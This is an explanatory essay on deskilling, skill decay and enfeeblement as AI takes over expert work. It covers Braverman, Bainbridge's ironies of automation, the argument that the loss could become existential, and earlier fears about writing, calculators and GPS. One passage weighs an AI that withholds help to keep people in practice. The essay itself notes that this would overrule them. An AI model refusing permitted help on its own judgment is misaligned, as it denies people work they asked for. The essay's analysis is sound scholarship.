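# Deskilling, enfeeblement and the loss of a society's competence

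## What it means for a society to lose competence

Deskilling is the loss of skill at work because the tools, or the design of the work, no longer require it. Sociologists debated deskilling in factories and offices in the 1970s. Doctors, engineers and AI researchers have since used the word for a larger concern. They worry that a society that hands its expert work to AI systems will gradually run out of people who understand the things it depends on, such as hospitals, power grids and water supplies. Others see this as ordinary progress, like the changes that freed most households from spinning their own thread. No one has observed a modern society lose its competence this way from beginning to end, so both sides argue from partial evidence.

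A society has lost competence in a system it needs when no group of people in it can run, repair or rebuild that system without the machines that now do so. Enfeeblement, a term the computer scientist Stuart Russell uses, is broader. It means a society-wide decline in human ability that results from reliance on machines and weakens people's power to manage their own affairs. Both definitions cover temporary as well as lasting losses, but only a lasting loss could amount to an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential.

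### Jobs, people and beginners

The best-known account of deskilling is *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) by Harry Braverman, a former coppersmith. His central case is the "scientific management" of Frederick Taylor, an American engineer of the early twentieth century. Under Taylor's method, managers studied how skilled men did a job and collected what they knew. A planning office kept that knowledge to itself and gave each man instructions, usually in writing and at least a day ahead, on what to do, how to do it and how long he had. Braverman called this the separation of conception from execution. Taylor wrote openly that his system would reach its full possibilities only when men of "smaller calibre and attainments", and therefore cheaper men, ran almost all the machines in the shop.

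When planning moved from the shop floor to a planning department, the machinists lost knowledge that the firm kept. Taylor told managers worried about cost that, apart from timing jobs, such a department did almost nothing the shop wasn't already doing, and only moved the brainwork to a few specialists. Braverman thought the move degraded the workers, but in his account, too, the knowledge stayed within the company. AI could break that pattern, because if software does both the planning and the execution, there may be no second group of people for the knowledge to move to.

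Taylor's defence was that everyone moved up, since the labourer took over some of the machinist's work and the machinist rose to harder work or became a foreman. Braverman granted that growing industries promoted some people in this way, but he thought these promotions hid a longer decline. In his account, newcomers from the farms had never known the old craft and took the job as they found it, so over generations the standard for what counted as "skill" fell. Critics replied that he had overstated deskilling and neglected "reskilling", as John Bellamy Foster records in his introduction to the 1998 edition. Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman’s Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) points out that Braverman himself insisted that the popular version of his thesis, in which capitalism steadily pushes workers into ever simpler jobs, was too simple. Whichever side is right, his remark about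 falling standards raises a problem for measurement, because people who are asked in a survey whether their work is skilled may never have seen the older job.

Skill decay is the decline of a person's ability because they have stopped practising it. Deskilling and decay often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A machinist whose job Taylor had stripped of skilled work could maintain his skills by practising at home, and a surgeon back from a year's leave may be rusty even though the job hasn't changed.

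Never-skilling is the failure to acquire an ability because a tool did the work the learner would have learned it from. Medical writers have popularized the term. In *Preserving clinical skills in the age of AI assistance*, Berzin and Topol (2025) set it beside deskilling and "mis-skilling", in which a doctor adopts the AI's errors or biases. They use "deskilling" to mean skill decay, the erosion of an ability a doctor already has, which readers familiar with Braverman can easily confuse with his sense of the word.

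The evidence for decay is stronger than the evidence for never-skilling. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026), a paper on medical training, cites direct clinical evidence that existing skills erode (the colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues), but it found no direct evidence of never-skilling in clinical trainees and treats it as a hypothesis. One reason may be that never-skilling is harder to detect, because an examiner has no earlier performance to compare against, as there is when a doctor gets worse. Decay also has a more obvious remedy, which is to resume the practice. Never-skilling can affect experienced doctors too, since they are still learners in unfamiliar areas of medicine. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) notes that they may meet a condition for which they have little or no mental pattern to go on.

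Some never-skilling does no harm. Tsim and colleagues repeat an example from Ke and colleagues: surgeons who trained after keyhole surgery became standard never learned to operate without it, and don't need to. But surgeons sometimes have to abandon a keyhole operation partway and open the patient up, so somebody in the hospital has to know how to do that.

### What a manual leaves out

How much any of this matters depends partly on whether the knowledge survives anywhere except in people. Codified knowledge survives in manuals, drawings, data or code. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people cannot fully put into words, and they pass it on through shared practice. "There are things that we know but cannot tell," wrote the philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) in *Tacit Knowing*. His everyday example was riding a bicycle, which he knew how to do without necessarily being able to say how he kept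 his balance. A rider may even have an entirely wrong idea of how it works and still be able to ride.

When people stop practicing a skill, the tacit part is most at risk, but how serious the risk is depends on how they could relearn it. If a town gave up bicycles for eighty years but kept every manual in its library, nobody there would be able to ride. People could learn again within a week or so, because falling off usually does little harm and learners know at once when they have made a mistake. Much industrial know-how is harder to relearn, because a mistake in a chemical plant can be very expensive and its cause may take days to find.

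### Running, repairing, rebuilding

In a town's water works, software may set the pumps and dose the chlorine. To run the plant by hand, an operator has to test the incoming water, judge the dose and open the valves in the right order. To repair it, someone has to find out why a pump has lost pressure, obtain the part and fit it. To rebuild it after a flood, the town needs engineers who can design a treatment plant and firms that can make the pumps. These firms depend on what economists call an industrial commons, meaning the skills, suppliers and engineering know-how that many manufacturers in a region share. The commons depends on cumulative culture, the knowledge built up over generations that no one could have invented alone.

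A town may be good at one of these and very bad at another. Most towns have never been able to rebuild their own waterworks. They buy that ability from elsewhere, which does them no harm as long as someone sells it.

A person, an organisation, a profession or a whole society can lose an ability, and a loss at one level need not mean a loss at the next. Suppose an operator has watched screens for ten years and can no longer dose by hand. A colleague on the next shift can cover for them. When the last such colleague retires, the utility has lost the ability, but the next town can send a crew. If training courses across the country drop manual dosing and the licensing exam stops testing it, the profession no longer passes on the skill, although for some years older operators will still have it and a few chemists could probably work it out. Society has lost the ability only when none of these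 people remain.

A group can lose an ability without any individual losing skill. If the only three operators at a water works take jobs in another city, they keep their skills, but nobody is left who can run the plant. A whole society could lose an ability in the same way if the people who have it retire while still skilled and nobody has learned from them. So a test of individuals, however good, can't by itself show what a society can do.

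When its automation fails, a utility needs fallback capacity, meaning the people, practice and equipment to keep the system going. The equipment is easy to forget, but knowing which valve to close is of little use if the valve has no handwheel.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic explanation of why skills fade just where people will need them most comes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about industrial process plants, with examples from flight decks. It starts from a designer who regards human operators as unreliable and automates whatever possible. The operators are left with the tasks the designer couldn't think how to automate, and the most important of these is taking over when the automatic system fails.

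When an operator has to take over from an automated system, something is probably wrong with the plant, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter load than usual but is likely to have the opposite. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. Manual skill, especially fine timing, deteriorates without use, so a veteran who has only been watching may now handle the plant like a beginner. They then have to correct their own corrections, and can't easily tell whether odd readings come from the fault or from their own actions.

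The operator's knowledge fades too, since people retrieve best what they use often. Bainbridge considers classroom teaching a poor substitute for that use, because trainees will not understand or remember much of it without practical exercises. An operator who takes over in an emergency also has no time to get a feel for what the process is doing. Operators of manual plants would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to do this.

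Watching is no easier, because experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log did not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The company had installed the computer because it did the job better than the operator, but then asked the operator to check the computer's work.

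Former manual operators were watching the automated plants of Bainbridge's day, and she also reported some concern that these plants were "riding on their skills", which later operators would not have. She had not measured the problem. In the terms above, the veterans faced decay and their successors would face never-skilling.

Her argument has limits, some of which she acknowledged. It applies where people have to take over from the machine. If a plant can be shut down simply and cheaply, she would have the machine do it. If a failure unfolds within seconds, she thought the response had to be automatic and reliable, and that engineers who couldn't provide one shouldn't build the plant if the consequences of failure were unacceptable. The studies she reviewed also had mixed results. In one, pilots on autopilot reported planning less deeply when conditions outside were abnormal, but planning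 more when the emergency was in the aircraft, presumably because the autopilot had freed them to think. She suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators, though she admitted that no simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has thought of. Her "final irony" was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the largest investment in training people.

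Nearly thirty years later, *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) used case studies from three fields to find where the ironies persisted. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) applies the argument to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks of several steps on their own. Its three authors work at Google DeepMind, which builds such systems. They expect agents to take the routine work and leave people the odd cases and serious failures, for which people would remain accountable without the experience to deal with them. They also argue that beginners in many fields become experts by repeating narrow tasks, and that firms are most likely to hand these tasks to AI first. They propose that systems occasionally give people work an AI could have done, even though this is less efficient. Like Bainbridge,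 they explain how skills could be lost but do not measure how much has been lost.

### Five claims

The worry about AI and society's competence is a chain of five claims:

1. People delegate a large share of some expert work to AI.
2. Practitioners lose the skill, or beginners never gain it.
3. Professions and organisations stop reproducing it: they no longer hire for it, teach it or examine it.
4. A need for the skill arises when the machine is absent or wrong.
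5. People cannot regain the skill in the time they have.

A permanent loss that matters requires all five claims to be true. If someone gave each claim an 80% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it were true, the chance of all five being true would be about one in three (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). The numbers are made up, but they show how a person can find every claim likely and still doubt the conclusion. The answer will also differ between systems, since a water works may be able to stop for an afternoon while an aircraft can't stop in midair.

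Surveys and usage records offer some evidence about delegation, but it is easy to read too much into them. Tsim and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Benton and colleagues in which 85.5% of graduate medical trainees said they already used AI tools for clinical decision support, academic writing and research. In the same survey, 97.1% reported no formal instruction in AI, and over a third of the trainees who knew the tools well reported low confidence. The usage figures combine help with a diagnosis and help with a journal article, and they don't measure how much of a doctor's work the tools do. Psychologists use the term cognitive offloading for having a tool or another agent do mental work that a person would otherwise do themselves. A profession in which nearly everyone uses AI may still offload little of its core work.

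Researchers can use experiments, field studies and tests of whole populations to investigate whether practitioners lose skills. Experiments can isolate a cause, but they usually last hours or weeks, far less than a forty-year career. Field studies cover real work, but with much less control over other factors. Population tests cover far more people, but it is hard to separate the effects of AI from those of everything else that changed in the same years.

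None of that shows whether a profession keeps training successors. Economic models can identify who has a reason to pay for the training and who would rather leave the cost to others, and histories of organisations and industries that gave up some kind of work show what became of the people who knew how to do it. Accident and outage reports show how people perform when their skill is needed, but they over-represent failures, because an operator who quietly prevents one seldom prompts an investigation.

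The claim about time compares how long a society can do without the skill with how long people would take to relearn it. Relearning takes longer as the last practitioners retire, so a loss that is easy to reverse this year may be very hard to reverse in twenty. Drills test people only over the first hours or days of a failure. Historical cases of lost technologies span decades or centuries, but they come largely from small or scattered populations without printed manuals, let alone AI that might help reteach the skill.

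## The argument that enfeeblement is an existential risk

A loss that gets harder to reverse every year could eventually become permanent. Writers imagined this long before AI systems existed. In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), a vast machine looks after everybody. Nobody has a useful job, and people fill their days with giving and hearing lectures at a distance. When the Machine starts to fail, nobody understands it well enough to repair it. The story raises the fear that such a life is hardly worth living even while the Machine works, and the fear that people will die when it stops. Later authors tend to stress one or the other.

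Stuart Russell brought the story into AI research. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, summarizes Russell's claim in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) that as AI systems take over more work, people gradually lose the knowledge and know-how to maintain their own civilization, until they resemble passengers on a ship that machines run. Russell thinks this could happen even after researchers have solved the control problem, which is how to keep power over machines more capable than people. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) imagines systems that hold back so that people have to exert themselves. He doubts that people would stick with such systems, because exertion is tiring and they might build ones that help a little more and protect human vigour a little less.

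Andrew Critch and David Krueger listed enfeeblement as risk type 2c in their research agenda ARCHES (2020). They defined it as people becoming physically or mentally weaker because of help or interference from AI systems, and they placed it among the social conditions that make catastrophes more likely. They reasoned that weakened people and institutions might mismanage dangerous technologies inherited from earlier generations. They were thinking mainly, though not only, of AI too powerful to stop, which such a society might release without recognising what it was.

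In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) add an explanation of why nobody might stop enfeeblement. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they cannot run without them. A government that depends on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to look after them, and an employer has a reason to listen to workers who can strike. If AI does the work, both reasons disappear, and competitors that use AI displace those that don't. Once people expect AI to take over a job, they also have less reason to train for it, which the paper calls anticipatory disinvestment, so the skill can start to disappear before any machine can do the work.

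Losing influence is still different from losing skill. Engineers could lose all their influence because nobody needs to hire them, yet remain excellent engineers. But if their grandchildren never learn engineering, the grandchildren couldn't run the power stations even if a later government gave them back control.

### Six premises

Combining these authors' claims gives an argument that runs roughly as follows:

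1. A person or firm that hands a task to an AI system that does it better or more cheaply usually acts reasonably.
2. Enough of these decisions together hand over nearly all the expert work a society depends on.
3. The society then stops producing people who can do that work.
4. Without such people, it can no longer judge the machines' work or take it back.
5. That inability lasts for good.
6. A society that can never again direct its own affairs has lost most of its future potential, however comfortable its members are.

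The premise about reasonable delegation is the easiest to accept. *When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) cites an insurance study in which Waymo's driverless cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers. A parent who puts a child in a driverless car makes a reasonable choice. If the country eventually has too few competent drivers, that parent bears only a tiny share of the blame, and most of the harm falls on other people.

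Going from many such decisions to nearly all expert work is a large step, which Kulveit and colleagues explain by competition. An expert needs years of training while a firm can copy software, so companies that insist on close human oversight fall behind. This is plausible for a logistics company, but a town's water works has no competitor, and its regulator can require it to employ licensed operators. Countries may also move at different speeds. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), a critique of scenarios like this one, lists uneven spread among the processes they leave out. As long as one country keeps its engineers, they can teach engineers elsewhere, so a permanent loss for humanity requires the skill to disappear everywhere.

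Hobbies keep some skills alive, such as sailing, but a society could still stop producing people with skills that hardly anyone practises for pleasure, such as dosing water with chlorine. Even if a few enthusiasts learned to do it, they couldn't staff a national water system.

The premise about judging the machines' work combines two separate abilities, doing a task and judging the result. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that people who leave financial planning and career decisions to AI may lose the ability to notice when its advice is inappropriate, and so depend on it more. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI as an extension of the mind, also locates the danger in AI taking over evaluation rather than in deskilling as such. Yet people often judge work they couldn't do. A patient knows whether the knee still hurts, and anyone can see that the tap has run dry. Judgment is much harder when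 results come late or have many causes, as with a pension fund or a cancer screening programme. But people who can't judge the details may still be able to replace whoever is in charge, so the premise also requires institutions to weaken along with skills.

In Critch and Krueger's version, the inability doesn't have to be permanent. Enfeeblement would only have to raise the risk of extinction for a century, because a war that killed everyone in that time would make the loss permanent. Suppose the yearly risk of extinction is 1 in 1,000. That adds up to about a 10% chance over a century (1 − 0.999^100), and doubling the yearly risk raises it to about 18%. But the AI systems that weaken people may also handle dangerous technologies better than skilled people ever did, and then the yearly risk could fall. This version therefore depends on how well people and AI systems manage the risk together,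 which a test of unaided people wouldn't measure.

### When the machines do as people ask

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to read its scans, and the system reads them well. The next year the hospital gives it the difficult scans too, and later it stops hiring junior radiologists. Everyone got what they asked for, but nobody asked the system to keep the radiologists in practice, because that would have cost money and was no one's job. This is why Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions is not enough.

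Krook supposes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, acts in humanity's best interests. He argues that people would still hand over their decisions to it, because deciding for themselves would lead to worse results.

Krook also holds that no reward can make up for the loss of autonomy, which creates a difficulty for the argument. If he is right, an AI that truly served people's interests would count their independence among them and would sometimes refuse to help. Rousse takes up a similar point from the writer Brian Christian, that a good carer often acts against someone's immediate wishes for their long-term good. But an AI that withheld help to keep people in practice would also be overruling them. The argument is therefore stronger for systems that give people what they ask for than for systems that protect their long-term interests,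 unless, as Russell fears, people get tired of the protective systems and build more obliging ones.

### How a loss could become permanent

To recover a lost skill, people have to notice that it is missing, want it back and have some way to learn it. The loss can last even if each of these conditions is met at some point, as long as they are never all met at once.

People would remain unable to relearn a skill only if its last practitioners had died, the surviving records were too thin to learn from, and no machine could teach it. The third condition is the least plausible while the machines are still running. An AI system that doses a town's chlorine correctly may well be able to teach a person to do it. It could set exercises, simulate faults and correct the learner's mistakes.

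AI teaching has limits, though. Part of the skill is tacit, so learners also need to practise on a real plant. And if they are learning the skill to check the AI, they shouldn't learn it only from the AI, because they may pick up the errors they are supposed to catch.

People will go on not wanting to relearn only if machines remain cheaper and reliable enough, and if law, fear, pride and curiosity give them no other reason to. Russell estimates in *Human Compatible* that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent, largely because societies would have fallen apart otherwise. He thinks the culture that rewards learning may decay quickly if that need disappears. A government could require some people to learn anyway, but later governments would have to keep paying for a skill that nobody had used in living memory.

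Not noticing seems the least stable of the three, because people could still learn from history books that humans once ran their waterworks. The more worrying possibility is that they might know this and still not realize that the machines now do the work badly. Critch and Krueger wanted societies to track human abilities partly so that they would notice such declines.

While the machines work, they could teach people the skills they have lost, but people have little reason to learn. If every machine stops at once, people urgently need those skills but have no machines to teach them. After a smaller failure, such as one town's system breaking down while its neighbours' systems still work, people have both a reason to learn and machines that can help. *The enrichment paradox (2026)*, a formal model of dependence on AI, finds that periodic AI failures strengthen human skill, but that recovery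 becomes extremely slow once skill is close to zero. Permanent loss is therefore most plausible if the machines almost never fail, or if they fail everywhere at once after a long period without trouble.

The obvious objection is that people relearn skills when they need them. Jedlička makes a similar argument about resistance. He complains that scenarios such as Kulveit and colleagues' contain only feedback that makes matters worse, so that society slides toward disaster without serious opposition. In his view, people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, and can slow or reverse a trend. A loss of skills could also slow or reverse, because a shortage of operators would raise their wages, and higher wages would attract students.

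Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance to be difficult because companies that profit from AI will use their wealth to influence the governments and cultures that might restrain them. Even if resistance succeeds, lost skills may take too long to rebuild. A public campaign may win in a few years, but training a generation of engineers takes longer, and a city can last only days without water. Jedlička's objection seriously weakens the claim that current trends naturally lead to enfeeblement. It does less to weaken the claim that enfeeblement could happen, because he argues that more futures are possible but doesn't show that the bad ones are impossible.

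### Know-how, autonomy or care

These authors disagree about what people would lose. Russell thinks it is mainly the knowledge and skills that keep a civilization running. On his view, teaching people those skills and giving them real work to practise on is a fairly clear remedy, though an expensive one.

Krook sees the central loss as autonomy, a person's capacity to determine the course of their own life. He compares humanity's future to a conservatorship, in which a judge transfers a person's right to make their own decisions to a guardian. His example is the singer Britney Spears, who lived under one from 2008 to 2021. A person under a conservatorship may be highly skilled, so retraining wouldn't restore their autonomy. The comparison is less helpful on permanence, because a court was able to end Spears's conservatorship, whereas humanity as a whole would have no outside judge to appeal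 to.

Rousse disagrees with Russell about what is most at risk, and thinks it is the capacity to care about anything. By care he means a group of skills that people have to keep practising. One is being open to things they hadn't planned for, such as falling in love with someone no menu of options would have suggested. Another is putting a vague unease into words that others can use, as happened when the phrase "sexual harassment" helped women organise against it. Care also involves committing oneself without a guarantee of success, and coordinating with others by making promises, keeping them and repairing things when they break down. An AI that writes everyone's messages and picks the best option for them takes away chances to practise all these skills.

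Rousse's account is the hardest to test, and he supports it with philosophy rather than measurements. If he is right, the wish to relearn might never return, because people who no longer cared how their society was run would have little reason to learn how to run it. But a loss of care wouldn't show that they had also lost the technical skill, and a society that still cared could be unable to repair its dams.

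### Comfort, and the power to change course

Someone could accept all of this and still doubt that it would be a catastrophe. If people are healthy, rich and happy, their situation may amount to no more than retirement. Critch and Krueger themselves left futures in which people survive without flourishing out of their agenda, partly because most readers wouldn't think of them as "existential" risks. Kulveit and colleagues, by contrast, count what they call relative disempowerment as an enormous loss of human potential. In that outcome, people may live better than they do now but lose the ability to direct the economy toward ends they have chosen.

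Krook replies with the image of the "happy slave", which slave owners in the American South used to defend slavery. He cites the abolitionist Frederick Douglass, who had escaped slavery and wrote that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. This reply to the retirement view is only partly convincing, because slave owners held people by force, while someone who lets an app choose dinner can cook something else tomorrow. The comparison works only once people can no longer take back the decisions they have handed over.

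Part of this dispute is about values, so two people could agree on every fact and still disagree. But even someone who sees nothing wrong with dependence has a practical reason to worry about it, because a society without any fallback capacity stays comfortable only as long as its machines keep working and keep serving it.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, judge whether delegation is an existential matter by whether people can take decisions back. People can keep meaningful agency without supervising every machine or understanding every component, as long as they can still challenge decisions and change the arrangements through their institutions. Delegation becomes existential only when they permanently lose that influence and every realistic means of restoring it.

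Sienicki and Sienicki use separate quantities for how much influence people have now and how likely they are to keep or regain it. They write present influence as H_agency(t), on a scale from 0 to 1. The chance of keeping or regaining it, given some hazardous process F, is

Q_agency = P(agency not permanently lost | F).

Neither a society's present influence nor its chance of recovering lost influence has an agreed measure, but the distinction is useful. Airline passengers have almost no influence over their flight while they are in the air, but they can get off when it lands. Similarly, a society could have little influence now and still be very likely to recover it. Even a century of dependence would not prove that the loss was permanent. Proving that would require explaining why recovery had become impossible, and the authors say such a claim needs its own evidence.

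It is fair to demand proof from anyone who says that a permanent loss has happened or will happen. But a government deciding whether to keep training operators can't wait for that proof, because by then nobody would be left to train them. It needs an estimate of the risk and of what prevention would cost.

Argument alone can show that reasonable people with obedient machines could still end up unable to run their own society, and that small failures along the way would make this less likely. It can't show how likely the outcome is, because that depends on facts such as how fast unused skills fade, whether employers keep paying to train beginners, and how long a trade survives after its customers have gone elsewhere.

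## Earlier fears about new tools, and the case that delegation is progress

People handed mental work to tools long before AI, and some worried about what this would do to their minds. Several of these worries are now old enough to compare with what happened, which gives a first check on the argument for enfeeblement.

### Writing and arithmetic

The oldest well-known example is in Plato's *Phaedrus*, where Socrates tells of Theuth, an Egyptian god who has invented letters and promises that they will improve memory. In Harold North Fowler's 1914 translation, King Thamus replies that writing "will produce forgetfulness", because people who trust in it will stop practising their memory. In another translation, he calls writing a potion "for reminding" that gives students only the appearance of wisdom.

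Thamus was probably right about memory. Few people today could recite a long epic, but nobody measured how much people remembered before they could write, so the size of the loss is unknown. He seems to have been wrong about wisdom. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), a review of how AI compares with human experts, notes that few people believe literacy has diminished human thinking. Writing also let people build on the work of strangers who died centuries earlier, which is much harder from memory alone.

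When pocket calculators reached schools in the 1970s, parents and teachers feared that children would never learn to do sums without them. Researchers could test this fear directly by comparing pupils who used calculators with pupils who learned the same material without them. In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart published a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 79 such studies from 1969 to 1982.

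On tests taken without calculators, average pupils who had learned with calculators did better in both computation and problem solving than those who had learned without them. Among pupils of high or low ability, calculators made no difference. The exception was the fourth grade (ages nine to ten), where calculator use harmed computation. Aimee Ellington pooled 54 studies in a 2003 meta-analysis, and Margondai and colleagues read both meta-analyses as showing that calculators improved pupils' skills rather than eroding them.

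So a tool that can do a task doesn't necessarily destroy the ability to do it by hand. But both groups of pupils were still taught mathematics, with calculators used in addition to the lessons. The results don't show what would happen if a school stopped teaching long division because calculators exist. The fourth-grade result may mean that calculators do harm while a child is still learning the procedure, though one bad result among so many comparisons could also be chance.

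### Search engines and satellite navigation

In 2011 Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner reported what became known as the Google effect. People who typed trivia statements into a computer remembered fewer of them if they expected the computer to save them than if they expected it to delete them. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, cautioned that the study hadn't involved the internet, and that people might have forgotten just as much if they had written the statements in a notebook or told them to a friend.

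Part of Sparrow's paper later failed to replicate. In 2018 a team from five laboratories repeated 21 experiments from the journals *Nature* and *Science*. According to the Center for Open Science's *Do social science research findings published in Nature and Science replicate?* (2018), eight produced no significant evidence for the original finding. One of the eight came from Sparrow's paper. It tested whether hard questions make people think of computers, so its failure has little bearing on whether people forget what they save.

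Schooler and Storm (2021), in *Saved information is remembered less well than deleted information*, reproduced the memory result, but only when a practice round had first shown people that the computer saved files reliably. It is sensible not to rely on a store that might lose the information. The result also fits Bainbridge's final irony, because if people memorise least where a system has proved most dependable, they will know least on the rare occasions it fails.

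The main long-term study of satellite navigation is by Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot (2020). They tested 50 regular drivers on navigation in virtual environments, and those who had used GPS more over their lives were worse at finding their way without it. Three years later they retested 13 of the drivers. According to a summary by Margondai and colleagues, habitual GPS use predicted a steeper decline in the kind of spatial memory that depends on the hippocampus, a part of the brain used in forming mental maps. Thirteen people are far too few to settle the matter, and because the researchers didn't decide who used GPS, something else about the heavy users may explain their decline.

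A much larger body of evidence points the other way. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2025 meta-analysis by Benge and Scullin of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used everyday technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that screens cause "digital dementia". But people who are already in cognitive decline may stop using computers, which would produce the same pattern. Cognitive impairment is also a broad outcome, so the result can't show whether people kept any particular skill, such as finding their way without a phone.

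### Failed fears and harmless losses

These cases had different outcomes, and not all of them were false alarms. The loss predicted for calculators mostly didn't happen. After adopting writing, people probably did lose the habit of memorising long texts, but they had little further use for it. Similarly, engineers who trained after electronic calculators became cheap mostly never learned to use a slide rule, and the bridges they design are no worse as a result.

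Only the calculator studies are evidence that tools can leave skills intact. Tools did remove the skills of memorizing epics and using slide rules, which is reassuring only because people turned out not to need them. Anyone who cites the slide rule to argue that AI will be harmless still has to show that people can do without the skill of running a water works.

Navigation is somewhere in between. If drivers are losing their sense of direction, it hardly affects them while their phones work, and perhaps delays them an hour when their phones fail. The same loss in an ambulance crew could be much more serious.

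### The case for delegation

Defenders of delegation can point out that everyone already depends on skills they don't have. A surgeon and a wheat farmer rely on each other's work, and both are better off than if each had tried to learn both jobs, because specialists get better at what they do. On this view an AI system is one more specialist, and a person who stops reading X-rays because a machine reads them better is like a surgeon who buys bread instead of growing wheat.

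Delegating work to software differs from the surgeon buying bread, because other people still know how to farm. A defender can answer that software may preserve knowledge more reliably than people do. When a radiologist retires, the hospital loses her forty years of practice, but it can keep copies of a program. This is a good answer for knowledge that the program contains, though the copy still needs chips, electricity and someone who can tell whether it is working properly.

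Delegation also frees effort for other things. In three memory experiments, people who saved one file before studying a second remembered the second better, as long as they could trust the computer to save the first. Early reviews of calculator research found that pupils with calculators tried more methods and were more willing to attempt hard problems. Human play in the board game Go improved after AI programs overtook the best players, and experiments with AI tutors test whether students can improve in a similar way.

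Philosophers have gone further and questioned whether a person who relies on a tool has lost anything. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a tool can be part of a person's mind. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes addresses in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address as someone else would recall it. They thought the notebook should count as part of his memory because it plays the same role, provided it is reliably available, easy to consult and automatically trusted. If they are right, testing a doctor without her AI is like testing Otto's memory without his notebook.

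AI has difficulty meeting the condition about trust, because users of a language model often should check its answers, whereas Otto doesn't check his notebook. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which models asked how sure they were mostly gave figures between 80% and 100%, whether or not they were right. They conclude that a well-used model is "consulted, not extended". Clark is more sympathetic. With Smart and Clowes, he has argued that language models that look things up in a store of documents have a structure close to the one the extended-mind theory describes.

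In 2019 José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold proposed a looser category, "AI extenders", which doesn't require the user to trust the tool automatically. They also pointed out that an extender, unlike a notebook, can adapt to its user, and that this brings risks of dependence, manipulation and atrophy. Under either description, the user still depends on the tool. Otto may have a good extended memory, but he can't find the museum if someone steals his notebook.

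The most practical version of the case is to judge the person and the tool together, by their results. Suppose a clinic makes 99 correct diagnoses in 100 when its doctors use AI. Without it, doctors who are in practice get 95 right, and doctors who are out of practice get 60. If the AI is unavailable for a share p of the time, a clinic that relies on it and lets its doctors' skills lapse will average

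99(1 − p) + 60p = 99 − 39p.

That is better than 95 if p is below about 10%. The numbers are invented, but they show how unreliable a tool could be before it made sense to refuse it.

The same calculation shows that using AI and keeping in practice are separate decisions. Doctors who use the AI but also stay in practice add 35p to the clinic's average, or about a third of a correct diagnosis in every hundred if the AI is down 1% of the time. By that measure, staying in practice is worthwhile only if it takes fairly few resources. But the average is the same whether the AI is down for three or four days every year or for one whole year in a century. The year-long outage would be much harder to manage, just as a town would struggle far more without its water works for a year than for an afternoon.

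Margondai and colleagues conclude from the experimental record that simply combining people and machines often gives worse results than the stronger of the two alone. The largest meta-analysis on this question, published by Vaccaro and colleagues in 2024, covers 106 experiments. Most of the experiments used simpler systems than today's, and their results varied widely. If the finding holds where AI is the stronger of the two, it supports delegating the whole task, and people would then lose even the practice they get from working alongside the machine.

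### Whether AI is different

*Position*, the paper on AI as part of the self, accepts that earlier tools often reorganised mental work without causing decline. Someone using a calculator still has to decide which sum to do. But the paper treats generative AI as different in kind, because generative AI also explains, weighs evidence and recommends what to do. It can search, filter, summarise and present an answer in one step, so the user misses the stages at which they might have noticed something odd.

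But people have also long delegated judgment to doctors, lawyers and accountants. A patient who follows medical advice without understanding it is usually making a reasonable choice, because other doctors trained and examined the doctor who gave it and could take away that doctor's licence. Delegating judgment to AI therefore looks much less dangerous for patients than for the medical profession, which has to keep enough judgment to examine the AI. According to Margondai and colleagues, the claim that AI is different because it composes thoughts is a hypothesis, and the support for it is early and methodologically limited.

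AI's breadth seems a more serious difference. When calculators took over arithmetic, pupils could spend the time on problem solving, which calculators couldn't do. If AI can also do the problem solving and whatever comes next, it is less clear what people should do with the time they save. Margondai and colleagues find that AI systems have repeatedly gone from well below expert level to expert level or above on a given kind of test in one to two years. Many jobs take a person longer than that to learn.

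They reply that the frontier is "jagged", with people still ahead in areas such as long projects that demand high reliability, problems unlike any seen before, and physical work. They add that this lead has been shrinking, so it is a weak basis for a forty-year career. A better reply is that electricity also spread into almost every kind of work, and hospitals responded by buying generators rather than by training staff to work by candlelight. Breadth alone needn't be fatal if there is a backup. But a backup generator supplies the same thing as the grid, while a second AI system is as good a backup only if it doesn't share the first one's faults.

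Anyone can own a calculator, and its maker can't change how it adds after selling it. But *Position* warns that AI could become an oracle, a central source that people consult instead of many separate ones. If most hospitals in a country use models from the same few companies, one error can affect all of them on the same day, and there may be no unaffected hospital nearby to help.

Defenders of delegation reply that concentration is a fault of the market, which governments can address without giving up delegation. Governments could require hospitals to use more than one supplier, or to keep a copy of a model they can run themselves. Satellite navigation also depends on a few operators, and drivers have accepted that. This reply is persuasive about outages but weaker about shared mistakes, because different companies may train their models on much the same material, and two suppliers could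 then give the same wrong answer.

### Losses that nobody missed

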